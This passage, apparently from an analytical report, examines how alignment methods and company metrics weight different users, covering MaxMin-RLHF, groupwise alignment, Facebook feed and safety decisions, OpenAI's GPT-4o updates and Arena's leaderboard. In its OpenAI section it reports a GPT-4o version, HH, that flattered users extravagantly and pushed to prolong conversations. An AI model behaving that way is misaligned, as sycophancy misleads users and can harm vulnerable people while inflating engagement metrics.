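In a smaller study, *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted one set of judgments in two ways without training any model. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts. Three people saw each prompt, and they could accept as many answers as they liked, since more than one can be right. For example, someone who asks when Malaysia became independent might want 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and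 Singapore to form Malaysia.

| Answer | Prompts where it is the single winner | Prompts where at least two of three people accept it | Total acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 79 | 212 |
| B | 36 | 80 | 220 |
| C | 14 | 73 | 193 |

A wins easily if only the top answer to each prompt counts. If every answer that a majority accepts counts, B is slightly ahead, with C close behind. For 79% of prompts, picking one winner discards another answer that most of the raters accepted.

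These figures would look much the same if people had accepted answers at random, however. Raters accepted 65% of the answers overall. If each acceptance were an independent event with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have at least two answers with majority support. And if ties went to the first answer listed, A would win about 56 prompts, B 31 and C 19. So A's apparent lead could come mostly from how ties are broken. The example still shows that a rule can create a clear winner out of nearly equal support, but it is weak evidence that the discarded answers reflect distinct cultural views. (The written reasons that participants gave are better evidence for that, and Chua and colleagues cite some that describe local customs.)

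### Protecting the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to change the weights deliberately. The researchers first measured how badly a single reward model serves a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences, and varied the ratio between the groups in the training data. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's picks. The last two columns show the average accuracy across the groups, first with the groups counted equally, as the researchers did, and then with each group weighted by its share of the raters.

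| Ratio | Majority | Minority | Groups weighted equally | Raters weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

At 10:1, the model predicts the minority's picks worse than a coin flip. A company that checked only accuracy over all raters (last column) wouldn't notice, because it is about the same as when the groups were equal. Going from 10:1 back to 1:1 would lower accuracy for the majority by about 5 percentage points and raise it for the minority by about 28.

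MaxMin-RLHF applies the maximin rule to groups of raters. It first sorts raters into groups by alternately assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their picks and refitting each model to its assigned raters. Training then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the assistant to raise that group's reward. In effect, the worst-served group has all the weight until another group falls below it.

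In one test, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward model produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. The majority lost little because a review can be both. The researchers then tested a larger model on three pairs of groups. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, first by the majority's standards and then by the minority's. (In the 1:1 column the groups are the same but equal in size.)

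| Pair of groups | One reward model, 10:1 | One reward model, 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.1 / 45.1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 57.5 / 60.0 |
| Second | 54.0 / 46.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 |
| Third | 56.0 / 45.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's figure by 10 to 15 points compared with the 10:1 model, and the majority's figure did not fall. But Chakraborty and colleagues trained it on evenly divided raters, so the 1:1 column is a fairer comparison, and it shows a minority gain of 2 to 8 points. With only 50 test prompts, chance could easily move one of these figures by 7 points. The results are consistent with helping a minority without hurting the majority, but they are too imprecise to rule out a modest loss for the majority.

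When users want incompatible things, any choice leaves some of them worse off than they could have been. Suppose one style of answer gives 95 users 8 units of welfare each and another five users 4 units each, while a second style gives everyone 5. The maximin rule chooses the second style because it is better for the worst-off users. Those five gain 1 unit each, but the other 95 lose 3 each, so total welfare falls by 280. Someone who gives absolute priority to the worst off would accept this loss, but a utilitarian would not.

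MaxMin-RLHF also has to identify the worst-served group, but raters' comparisons can't show who is worse off. Engineers could instead compare each group's gain over the original model, but that would protect the group that had gained least, even if it was already the best off.

Very small groups pose another difficulty for MaxMin-RLHF, because it learns each group's reward model from that group's own data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) questions whether the method protects a minority that makes up a small share of the raters. A similar problem arose in the sign estimator's tests when the researchers divided the twins into more segments.

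### Giving groups different answers

A chatbot can reduce the conflict between users by giving them different answers. In a simple example, two equally common types of user prefer different answers out of two, and each type gets 1 unit of welfare from its preferred answer and nothing from the other. If everyone gets the same answer, or the same random mix, average welfare is 0.5. If the company knows each user's type, it can give each user their preferred answer and raise the average to 1.

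Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a method for doing this with groups that may overlap, such as women and people over 45. A separate model for every combination of groups would need too much data, since ten groups can form over a thousand combinations. Their method instead keeps one mix of answers for each group. When a user arrives, it blends the mixes of all the user's groups, and the user compares two answers. The method then makes the winning answer more likely in each of those mixes, and gives more influence to the mixes that would have done better than the blend.

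With enough comparisons, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, a distortion of at most *D*(*k*). Each group's distortion is measured against the best single mix for that group. The data needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but halving a group's size roughly doubles the total number of comparisons needed to reach the same precision for that group.

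The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The learning methods received one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers used other people's full ratings to measure welfare. They looked at the whole population and five subgroups: women, people aged 45 or over, people with little coffee expertise, people with children and people who work from home. In a second test, they used 1,497 sets of ratings of six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, which the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 produced while playing different personas.

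The table shows the distortion for whichever group did worst in each run, averaged over many runs. A value of 1.28 means the best single mix for that group would have given it 28% more welfare.

| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Blending mixes by group | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm, one mix for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
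| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, the worst-served group would have done better with a random coffee than with either method that learned one mix for everyone. Both methods raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several subgroups. When the researchers let Nash learning move further from giving every option an equal chance, the population as a whole did better, but women, older people and people with little expertise did worse. These were the groups whose preferences had differed most from the population's in an earlier sample. Random choice did badly in the second test partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

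Blending by group lowered distortion in every group the researchers examined, and the population as a whole also did slightly better than under Nash learning (0.99 against 1.005). Individuals could still lose, and the group averages would not show this. For example, a woman who shares the majority's taste in coffee might be better off with the mix for everyone than with one adjusted towards other women's tastes.

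Overlapping groups also bring back unequal weights. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user, who each get 1 unit from answer A and nothing from answer B. One group contains types 1 and 2, and another contains types 2 and 3. If only type 2 receives A, each group's average is one half, but the population's average is one third. Type 2 counts in both groups, so a system judged on its group averages could look better than it is by serving people who belong to several groups.

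The researchers describe both tests as exploratory. They chose the coffee groups by hand after looking at some of the data, and included groups whose preferences differed from everyone else's, so the large gains may not carry over to groups chosen another way. They also converted ratings into welfare by treating every step on the five-point scale as equal and the lowest rating as zero. Distortion is a ratio, so doubling the welfare numbers of everyone in a group would not change that group's distortion, but moving the zero would. A group that gets 0.50 and could have had 0.64 has a distortion of 1.28. If the lowest rating counts as 0.5 instead of zero, and every other rating rises by the same amount, the figures become 1.00 and 1.14, and the distortion falls to 1.14.

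### Advertisers and users in one total

In the studies so far, all the people whose welfare counts are users or raters. Liu and colleagues, whose model of advertising in chatbot answers adds the advertisers' value to the user's, tested what happens when the platform changes the user's weight. Their simulated assistant recommends restaurants in a food court. It can promote QuickBite, which sells fast food, and Thai Spice Garden, each with a strength from 0 to 4. One language model wrote answers for five imagined customers, and GPT-4o-mini estimated how good each answer was for the customer and for each restaurant. The platform picks the two strengths that maximize

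QuickBite's score + Thai Spice Garden's score + *w* × the user's score,

where *w* is the weight on the user and the user's score is an average over the five customers.

| Weight on the user | Chosen strengths (QuickBite, Thai) | QuickBite | Thai Spice Garden | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4, 4 | 52.4 | 73.6 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 2, 2 | 51.6 | 72.5 | 63.8 |
| 5 | 2, 4 | 44.2 | 77.2 | 65.6 |

Raising the user's weight from 0.2 to 1 makes the platform promote both restaurants less. Each restaurant loses about 1 point, and the user gains nearly 4. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 makes the platform promote Thai Spice Garden more, because customers do best on average when the assistant favours it. Thai Spice Garden gains nearly 5 points, more than the user's gain of about 2, while QuickBite loses more than 7.

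Averaging the user's score over customers can also hide differences among them. In one pair of sample answers for a customer who wanted a healthy lunch, the user's score fell from 73 when both restaurants had strength 2 to 46 when both had strength 4. The average over all five customers fell by only about 4 points between the same settings. A higher *w* protects this average, but not necessarily each customer.

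A language model produced all of these scores, and no real customers or restaurants took part. The simulation also had to put a user's satisfaction on the same scale as a restaurant's commercial benefit. The researchers scored the user from 0 to 70, and they acknowledge that this choice is itself a weight, because satisfaction has no direct price. If they had used 0 to 140 and left *w* at 1, the user's score would have counted twice as much. The platform would then have preferred the last of the three settings in the table, with strengths of 2 and 4, to the one it chose at *w* = 1.

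The other simulations that report average welfare depend on similar choices. For the coffee drinkers, a step from 3 to 4 is worth the same to everyone. For the digital twins, welfare is measured in units of the randomness in their picks, so a twin whose picks GPT-4o-mini makes less randomly has larger gains and losses. Researchers can change the weights in such a simulation and measure who gains and who loses, as these studies did. But they have to put everyone's welfare on one scale first, and a different scale would give people different weights, so the results can't show which weights are right.

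## Decisions at Facebook, OpenAI and a public leaderboard

Companies rarely publish measurements showing who gained and who lost when they made these choices for real users. Outsiders learn about the choices mostly from leaked documents, journalists' interviews and the companies' own statements after something went wrong. These sources often identify the metric and the people who objected to it.

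### Sparing Sharing at Facebook

Facebook's software chooses posts for people's feeds partly by how much other people interact with them. Morris writes in *Three billion people using one website… what could go wrong?*, a review of Jeff Horwitz's book *Broken Code*, that by 2014 one of the company's main metrics was the time each user spent on the site. Likes, shares and comments counted too. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* that someone who interacted with 1,500 posts had more influence on the recommendations than someone who interacted with 15, which would mean 100 times the influence if every interaction counted equally.

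Heavy Facebook users who like and share a lot have influence beyond their share of total hours, because they also affect which posts other people see that day. In a passage collected in Goodreads' *Broken Code Quotes*, Horwitz compares the system to a democracy in which people can vote as often as they like.

Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, joined Facebook in January 2017 to lead a team working against spam, clickbait and fake news in the feed. Facebook's researchers found that the most active accounts were far more partisan than ordinary ones. Some were on the site up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Uribe's team proposed a change called Sparing Sharing, which would reduce the spread of posts that these hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. Posts popular on the far right and far left would lose the most reach,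 and people in the political middle would gain influence. Facebook's data scientists also thought the change would make the site harder to manipulate.

Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of policy, objected. According to people who heard him, he asked what would happen to a troop of Girl Scouts who became super-sharers to sell their cookies, and said it would be unfair to hold back the platform's most dedicated users. Kaplan later told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he didn't remember mentioning the Girl Scouts, but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings.

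Kaplan had a point, because people who share a lot may also care a lot, and a rule that gives everyone equal influence ignores that. But people also share more when they have more free time, and bots can share constantly without caring at all. His example is also about the people who share posts, while far more people receive them, and a post that suits its most active fans may be worth little to everyone else.

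The dispute reached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. People briefed on the meeting said he told the team to go ahead but to cut the weighting by 80%, and asked them not to bring him anything like it again. How much influence this left to hyperactive users depends on a formula that Horwitz and Seetharaman don't give. If the full proposal would have made the person with 1,500 interactions count the same as the person with 15, a fifth of that reduction would leave the first person with the influence of 1,203 interactions, or 80 times as much as the second. If the formula instead raised each person's number of interactions to a power between 1 (no correction) and 0 (full correction), a fifth of the correction would mean a power of 0.8 and a ratio of about 40 to 1.

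Several of the team's proposals also raised political concerns, because they would have affected conservative users and publishers in the United States more than liberal ones at a time when the company faced accusations of bias against conservatives. Uribe told the reporters that the opposite was true in other countries. He left within the year, frustrated that executives judged such changes by their effect on American politics. Kaplan said he had been trying to bring discipline and rigour to the review of changes with unintended consequences. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the review process, thought it had been reasonable to worry that engineers might let their own politics influence the site.

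A few related changes survived in weaker form. One promoted news stories that drew engagement from a broad range of users, which is closer to counting people than counting clicks. In January 2018, Zuckerberg changed product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". Fortune (2018) reported that he expected time on the site and some measures of engagement to fall at first. But the new metric gave extra weight to comments, reshares and emoji reactions, and Morris writes that staff immediately saw a problem, because a small number of accounts with edgier, more partisan posts were the most prolific. Changing how much a comment counts relative to a like doesn't reduce the advantage of people who do a lot of both.

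Nobody has published a test of the full proposal, so it is hard to say how much users lost when Zuckerberg weakened it. There is some reason for caution about its political benefits. In an experiment Morris cites, researchers reduced politically like-minded content in people's Facebook feeds for three months before the 2020 US election and found no measurable effect on hostility between parties, ideological extremity or belief in false claims. The experiment tested a different change, but it shows that a less partisan feed doesn't necessarily reduce partisanship.

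### Safety spending and revenue by country

Facebook also had to decide how much effort to put into protecting people in each country from misinformation and incitement. *A whistleblower's power* (2021), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, draws on documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen. It cites a 2020 summary in which 84% of the company's efforts against misinformation went to the United States. The other 16% covered every other country, including India, France and Italy.

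Other outlets put the US share at 87% but described the budget differently. TIME said it was for time spent classifying misinformation, while NZ Herald said it was for developing detection algorithms. TIME also reported that North Americans made up about 10% of daily users. By those figures, Facebook spent at least 60 times as much per user in the United States as elsewhere.

American users also brought in much more money. Zacks' *Meta Platforms (META)* lists Facebook's yearly revenue per user by region, and the table below sets the 2020 figures beside Facebook's ranking of countries from the end of 2019. According to Platformer's *The tier list*, the ranking sorted countries into tiers for protection around elections. The top tier got "war rooms" that monitored the network continuously. The second tier got similar resources with less enforcement, and most of the world got help only if a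 moderator escalated a problem.

| Region | Revenue per user, 2020 | Countries in the top tier | Countries in the second tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | $163.86 | United States | None |
| Europe | $50.95 | None | Germany, Italy |
| Asia-Pacific | $13.77 | India | Indonesia |
| Rest of the world | $8.76 | Brazil | Iran, Israel |

The Logic wrote of the leaked documents that moderation "follows the money, not the population". The match between spending and revenue is suggestive, but it doesn't establish why Facebook divided its spending as it did. The top tier included India and Brazil, whose regions brought in little money per user, but no European country. Spending was also divided much less evenly than revenue. The Logic reports that the United States and Canada supplied nearly half of revenue in the second quarter of 2021. If they had a tenth of the users, each brought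 in about nine times as much as a user elsewhere, while the gap in spending to counter misinformation was 60 times.

The 2020 presidential election may also explain some of the spending on the United States. Software that detects misinformation in English can be used in other English-speaking countries, so some of the "American" spending may have protected people elsewhere. Miranda Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that the company followed United Nations principles for weighing how many people a harm affects, how severe it is and whether the company can design an effective remedy. A Facebook spokeswoman said that native speakers reviewed posts in more than 70 languages.

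Those criteria don't easily account for all the gaps, though. Facebook had placed Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the countries at highest risk, but it had no software for detecting misinformation in any of them. According to an internal note, building hate-speech detection for a country typically took a year after Facebook made that country a priority. The delay also meant that changes to the feed affected countries differently. According to a passage in Goodreads' collection, if a change made sensational posts spread more worldwide, Facebook could reduce their spread again in the United States or Germany, but had no way to do so in many poorer markets. An average over all users would have combined people who had this protection with people who didn't.

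To infer welfare weights with the method of Kasy and Abebe, an analyst would need to know how much harm another dollar would have prevented in each country, not just how much the company spent per person. If a dollar would have prevented ten times as much harm in Ethiopia as in the United States and the company still spent it in the United States, the decision would be optimal only if harm to an American counted at least ten times as much as the same harm to an Ethiopian. If detection in Ethiopia would have cost a lot and caught little, the same budget could be consistent with equal weights.

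Revenue per user also depends on the advertising market where a person lives. GlobalData attributes the higher figures in North America and Europe mainly to larger and more mature advertising markets. Meta, Facebook's parent company, reported $201 billion in revenue for 2025, 39% of it from the United States and Canada. That share is based on the addresses of Meta's customers, who are mostly advertisers, so money from an advertiser in Asia that reaches Americans counts towards Asia.

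### OpenAI's HH update

OpenAI started tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, said this was controversial at a company where staff had previously judged products by how impressive the research was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that by April 2025 the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

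That month the company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people got by default. Engineers made many versions, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, finishing the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly, and one showed it saying that a café selling soggy cereal had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. It went back to GG, a version from March that was also too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive,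 had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, but OpenAI wanted to keep GG's improvements in maths, science and coding over the version before it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the flattery partly to a reward the update added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company said this reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also said it had chosen good test results over the doubts of a few experts, which it called "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

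The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, although some felt the model was slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release.

Thumbs-up clicks give more weight to people who click more often, while daily return counts each person at most once a day. HH still did well on both daily return and users' preferences between answers. Counting people instead of clicks would not have revealed the flattery problem, because flattery can please people and bring them back without making them better off.

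Both kinds of metric can also miss serious harm to a small group. Suppose an update makes 9,993 of 10,000 users better off by 1 unit of welfare each and the other seven worse off by 2,000 units each. Total welfare falls by about 4,000 units. If all seven quit, the number of daily users falls by at most 0.07%, which a small gain among the others would hide. If the seven instead come back more often because they have become dependent on the chatbot, the metric goes up.

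The 0.07% figure is real, though its consequences in this example are invented. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. The sample doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT had made worse, and OpenAI took it months after HH, which was available for only a few days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Those cases can't show how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without the chatbot.

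The complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw HH were no more representative of its users than the thumbs-up clicks. People who post about a chatbot online are more vocal than most, and a majority of users might still have chosen HH. OpenAI argued that a model can be unsafe if it validates doubts, fuels anger or encourages impulsive decisions, and that the company has to interpret what users' feedback means. It didn't argue that most people disliked HH. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In effect, this gave the company's experts a veto over the metric without changing the weights inside it.

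OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company wants to help people thrive and reach their goals, and that it looks at whether they return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. That inference is reasonable when someone returns with a new tax question, but weaker when they return because they can't stop using it.

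GPT-5 flattered people less and pushed back more against delusions, and outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. That target rewards changes that bring people back the next day, for good reasons or bad, but not changes that keep someone online all night. The difference matters because OpenAI's research with MIT had found the worst outcomes among the heaviest users. OpenAI hasn't said how large HH's lead in daily return was, or whether it mostly brought back occasional users or people who already relied on ChatGPT.

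### Removing and restoring GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days Altman said that paying customers could keep it. He added that the company would decide when to retire the model by watching how many people used it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

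By headcount this is an easy decision, because one group outnumbered the other 999 to 1. The size of the smaller group is less clear. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote that hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each day, which would put the group at several hundred thousand.

The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who could choose it. OpenAI divided by all users, but it had restored the model only for paying users. If one user in 20 had a subscription, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Subscribers also had to pick GPT-4o over a newer default, so someone who liked both models about equally probably wasn't counted.

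OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. It says it brought the model back after hearing from some Plus and Pro subscribers, who wanted time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Someone on the free plan might have been just as attached to it. Charging for access is one way to find out who cares most, but like any measure of willingness to pay, it excludes some people who care a great deal and have little money.

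A revenue target would not have protected GPT-4o's users for long either. If 100,000 people each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 million a year. But if the company retired the model, it would lose only the payments of those who cancelled, and it would save the cost of running it. An attached user who complained but kept paying would not affect this calculation.

The best argument for keeping GPT-4o is that some users were strongly attached to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes people who begged Altman to save the model and others who tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's developer service, where it was still available. During a live podcast with Altman, the host said that thousands of messages about the model were coming in. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told the reporter that some users might grieve as they would for a friend. Even if retiring the model benefited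 everyone else slightly, total welfare would fall if each GPT-4o user lost more than 999 times as much as the average other user gained. That could happen if the others only got slightly faster improvements to a model they already liked.

But a strong attachment to a chatbot doesn't necessarily mean that someone is better off with it. Johnson thought a friendly chatbot could help some people, such as those who are socially isolated, practise social skills. OpenAI had added safeguards to newer models partly to discourage the kind of relationship that some people had with GPT-4o. If those relationships were harmful, the most attached users might have had the most to gain from losing the model, even though they suffered most in the short run. The protests show that some people cared intensely, but not whether the relationships helped or harmed them, or how many attached users never posted anything.

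OpenAI also tried to reduce the conflict by letting different people get different answers. Users could choose a friendly style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was, options that OpenAI said were shaped by feedback about GPT-4o. But some GPT-4o users said the newer model wasn't the same, and a warmth setting can't help someone attached to a particular model.

### Arena's public ranking

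Volunteers who aren't customers can influence which models companies release. Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, lets anyone type a request and see answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a public ranking. Arena says these votes have changed how companies train models and which ones they release.

Arena fits all the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF, but it scores whole AI models instead of single answers. The site compares these scores to chess players' Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a 70-point lead means winning about 60% of the time.

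As in RLHF, a person who votes more has more influence. Suppose ten enthusiasts vote 100 times each between models X and Y and choose X 60% of the time, while 1,000 occasional visitors vote once each and choose X 45% of the time. X wins 52.5% of the votes and ranks first. If every user counted equally, X would get 45% and Y would rank first.

Anyone who uses Arena's ranking to choose a model for the public needs to know whether its voters resemble the public, though Arena can produce the ranking without knowing this. MessengerBot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026) repeats the site's own figures of more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and about 60 million conversations a month. By April 11, 2026, its text ranking had 5.78 million votes on 339 models, so one month's conversations outnumbered all the votes in that ranking by about ten to one. Most conversations evidently don't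 end in a vote that counts there, so the ranking reflects the people who choose to vote and the requests they bring. Visitors from 150 countries could still include very few people from most of those countries, or very few who write in a particular language.

The site also adjusts for style. The Bradley–Terry formula can include extra terms for features of an answer, such as its length:

P(*a* over *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) + γ × (difference in length)).

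If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the fit gives γ a positive value and attributes those wins to length instead of to the model. Suppose two models are otherwise equally good, but one always writes longer answers and wins 60% of the time because of it. The adjustment would turn its 70-point lead into a tie. The adjustment makes sense if voters are impressed by long answers that don't help them. But some people want more detail, and the adjustment also removes their preference from the score.

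Other safeguards protect the votes. LMArena hides models' names while people compare them so that a company's reputation doesn't sway the result. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but LMArena leaves those votes out of the public ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that organized voting could distort such rankings on a site without defences, and its researchers worked with Arena's developers on countermeasures. These measures make it more likely that a vote expresses a real person's opinion of an answer, but they don't change how much one person's opinion counts relative to another's.

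AI companies can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Under a policy that Arena (2026) updated in April, a company that wants such a model's score listed must publicly commit to making the model available within two weeks of the score's release, and must give Arena access for at least 30 days. If the company withdraws access sooner, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can evaluate the model again. These rules make it harder to advertise a score for a model that the public never gets to use. But a company can still test several versions and release the one that voters like best, so Arena's voters help choose the version that all later users get.

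## Who the heavy users, paying users and raters are

Arena's voters, ChatGPT's subscribers and Facebook's most active users each count for more than other people under some metric. This would do little harm if they wanted the same things as everyone else. In the 100-user example, the heavy users supplied 77% of the hours, but a company that maximized hours would still have shipped the right version if the other 90 users had preferred the same one. Usage data and surveys give some idea of how different these groups are.

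### How concentrated chatbot use is

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, an average of about 26 each. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks messages down by topic, plan, region, age and type of first name, but not by how much each person uses ChatGPT. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these figures what share of messages the most active tenth of users sends.

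OpenAI could probably work out how far heavy users' requests differ from everyone else's by comparing the topics in two samples that Chatterji and colleagues drew from the same group of about 130,000 users. The first sample represented people in proportion to how many messages they sent, as a pooled average does. The second included at most six messages from each person, so someone who had sent 6,000 counted no more than someone who had sent six.

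OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* reports that the user at the 95th percentile of Plus subscribers uses seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as the median subscriber, who pays the same price. Per message, the heavier user uses almost three times as much. If both figures describe the same people, the heavier user also sends a little over twice as many messages. The figures don't cover the most extreme users, who are above the 95th percentile.

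*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) tracked about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. The number of days each person used it roughly followed a power law, meaning that most people used it on few days and a few used it on very many. People who used it on more days also had more conversations per day and sent more messages in each, so messages must have been even more concentrated among heavy users than days of use were.

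The heavier users also wanted somewhat different things. The table shows the percentage of conversations on several subjects.

| Subject | People active on 1–10 days | People active on 26 or more days |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Professional writing | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Small talk | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% |

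If Microsoft could improve either professional writing or small talk, its choice would depend on whether it counted people or messages. Light users had more than twice as many conversations of small talk as of professional writing, while heavy users had more of professional writing. The choice between programming and travel would not depend on the counting method, because both groups talked about programming more than travel.

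Hicke and Tomlinson found little sign that light users of a chatbot eventually become like heavy users, which leaves little support for tuning it to heavy users on those grounds. Heavy users already behaved differently in their earliest conversations, and the gaps between light and heavy users were about ten times larger than the changes in any group over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports more change. Six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. But the count of tasks tried is a running total, which can't fall, and people can send more messages without changing what they ask for.

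Heavy users can also influence models through public data. Researchers train models and build benchmarks with WildChat, which contains conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing what they typed. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its mix of requests was closest to that of Copilot's heaviest users. Even among WildChat's lightest users, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% were creative writing. A company that tests its models on WildChat therefore gives extra weight to the kinds of requests heavy users make, even if its own metrics count each customer once.

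Posting about ChatGPT is much less concentrated than using Copilot. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counted 89,346 people who had posted on a Reddit forum about the chatbot. They averaged 1.53 posts each, and only 32 posted more than 50 times. About half of each day's posts came from people posting for the first time. A few prolific accounts therefore can't have written most of the posts, though people who post even once may still differ from the hundreds of millions who never do.

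### Who pays

ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. That is about one subscriber for every 12 users, and a target based only on subscription revenue would count the others only if they might start paying. The 100 million includes business subscriptions, and OpenAI hasn't said how many. In February 2026 it reported more than 50 million individual subscribers and over 900 million weekly users, or about one subscriber for every 18 users.

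OpenAI's data show how often people on each plan use ChatGPT for work, but not how much subscribers earn, so outsiders can't tell how far a revenue target would favour richer people.

In workplaces, the people who use a chatbot most are often junior. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm, while managers, directors and executives sent fewer. Counting total messages would therefore give more weight to junior staff, whereas counting revenue would give more to whoever decides whether the firm renews its contract, who may hardly use the product.

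### Age, gender and country

The mix of people who send messages to ChatGPT has changed quickly. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) reviewed OpenAI's figures for a million messages a month from adults on individual accounts.

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From people with typically feminine first names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
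| From people aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From people aged 65 or over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

If OpenAI had maximized total messages throughout this period, 18- to 24-year-olds' share of the total would have fallen by more than a fifth, even with the metric unchanged. These figures can't show whether the average young person sent fewer messages, because a group's share also falls when other people join. They also leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming's share fell partly because programmers moved to other tools.

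Different groups use ChatGPT for different things. In the 2025 study, about 23% of messages from people under 26 were for work. The share rose with age, except among people aged 66 or over, where it was 16%. People with typically feminine names sent relatively more messages about writing and practical guidance, while people with typically masculine names sent relatively more about technical help, information and images. These are average differences, and many young women use ChatGPT to write code.

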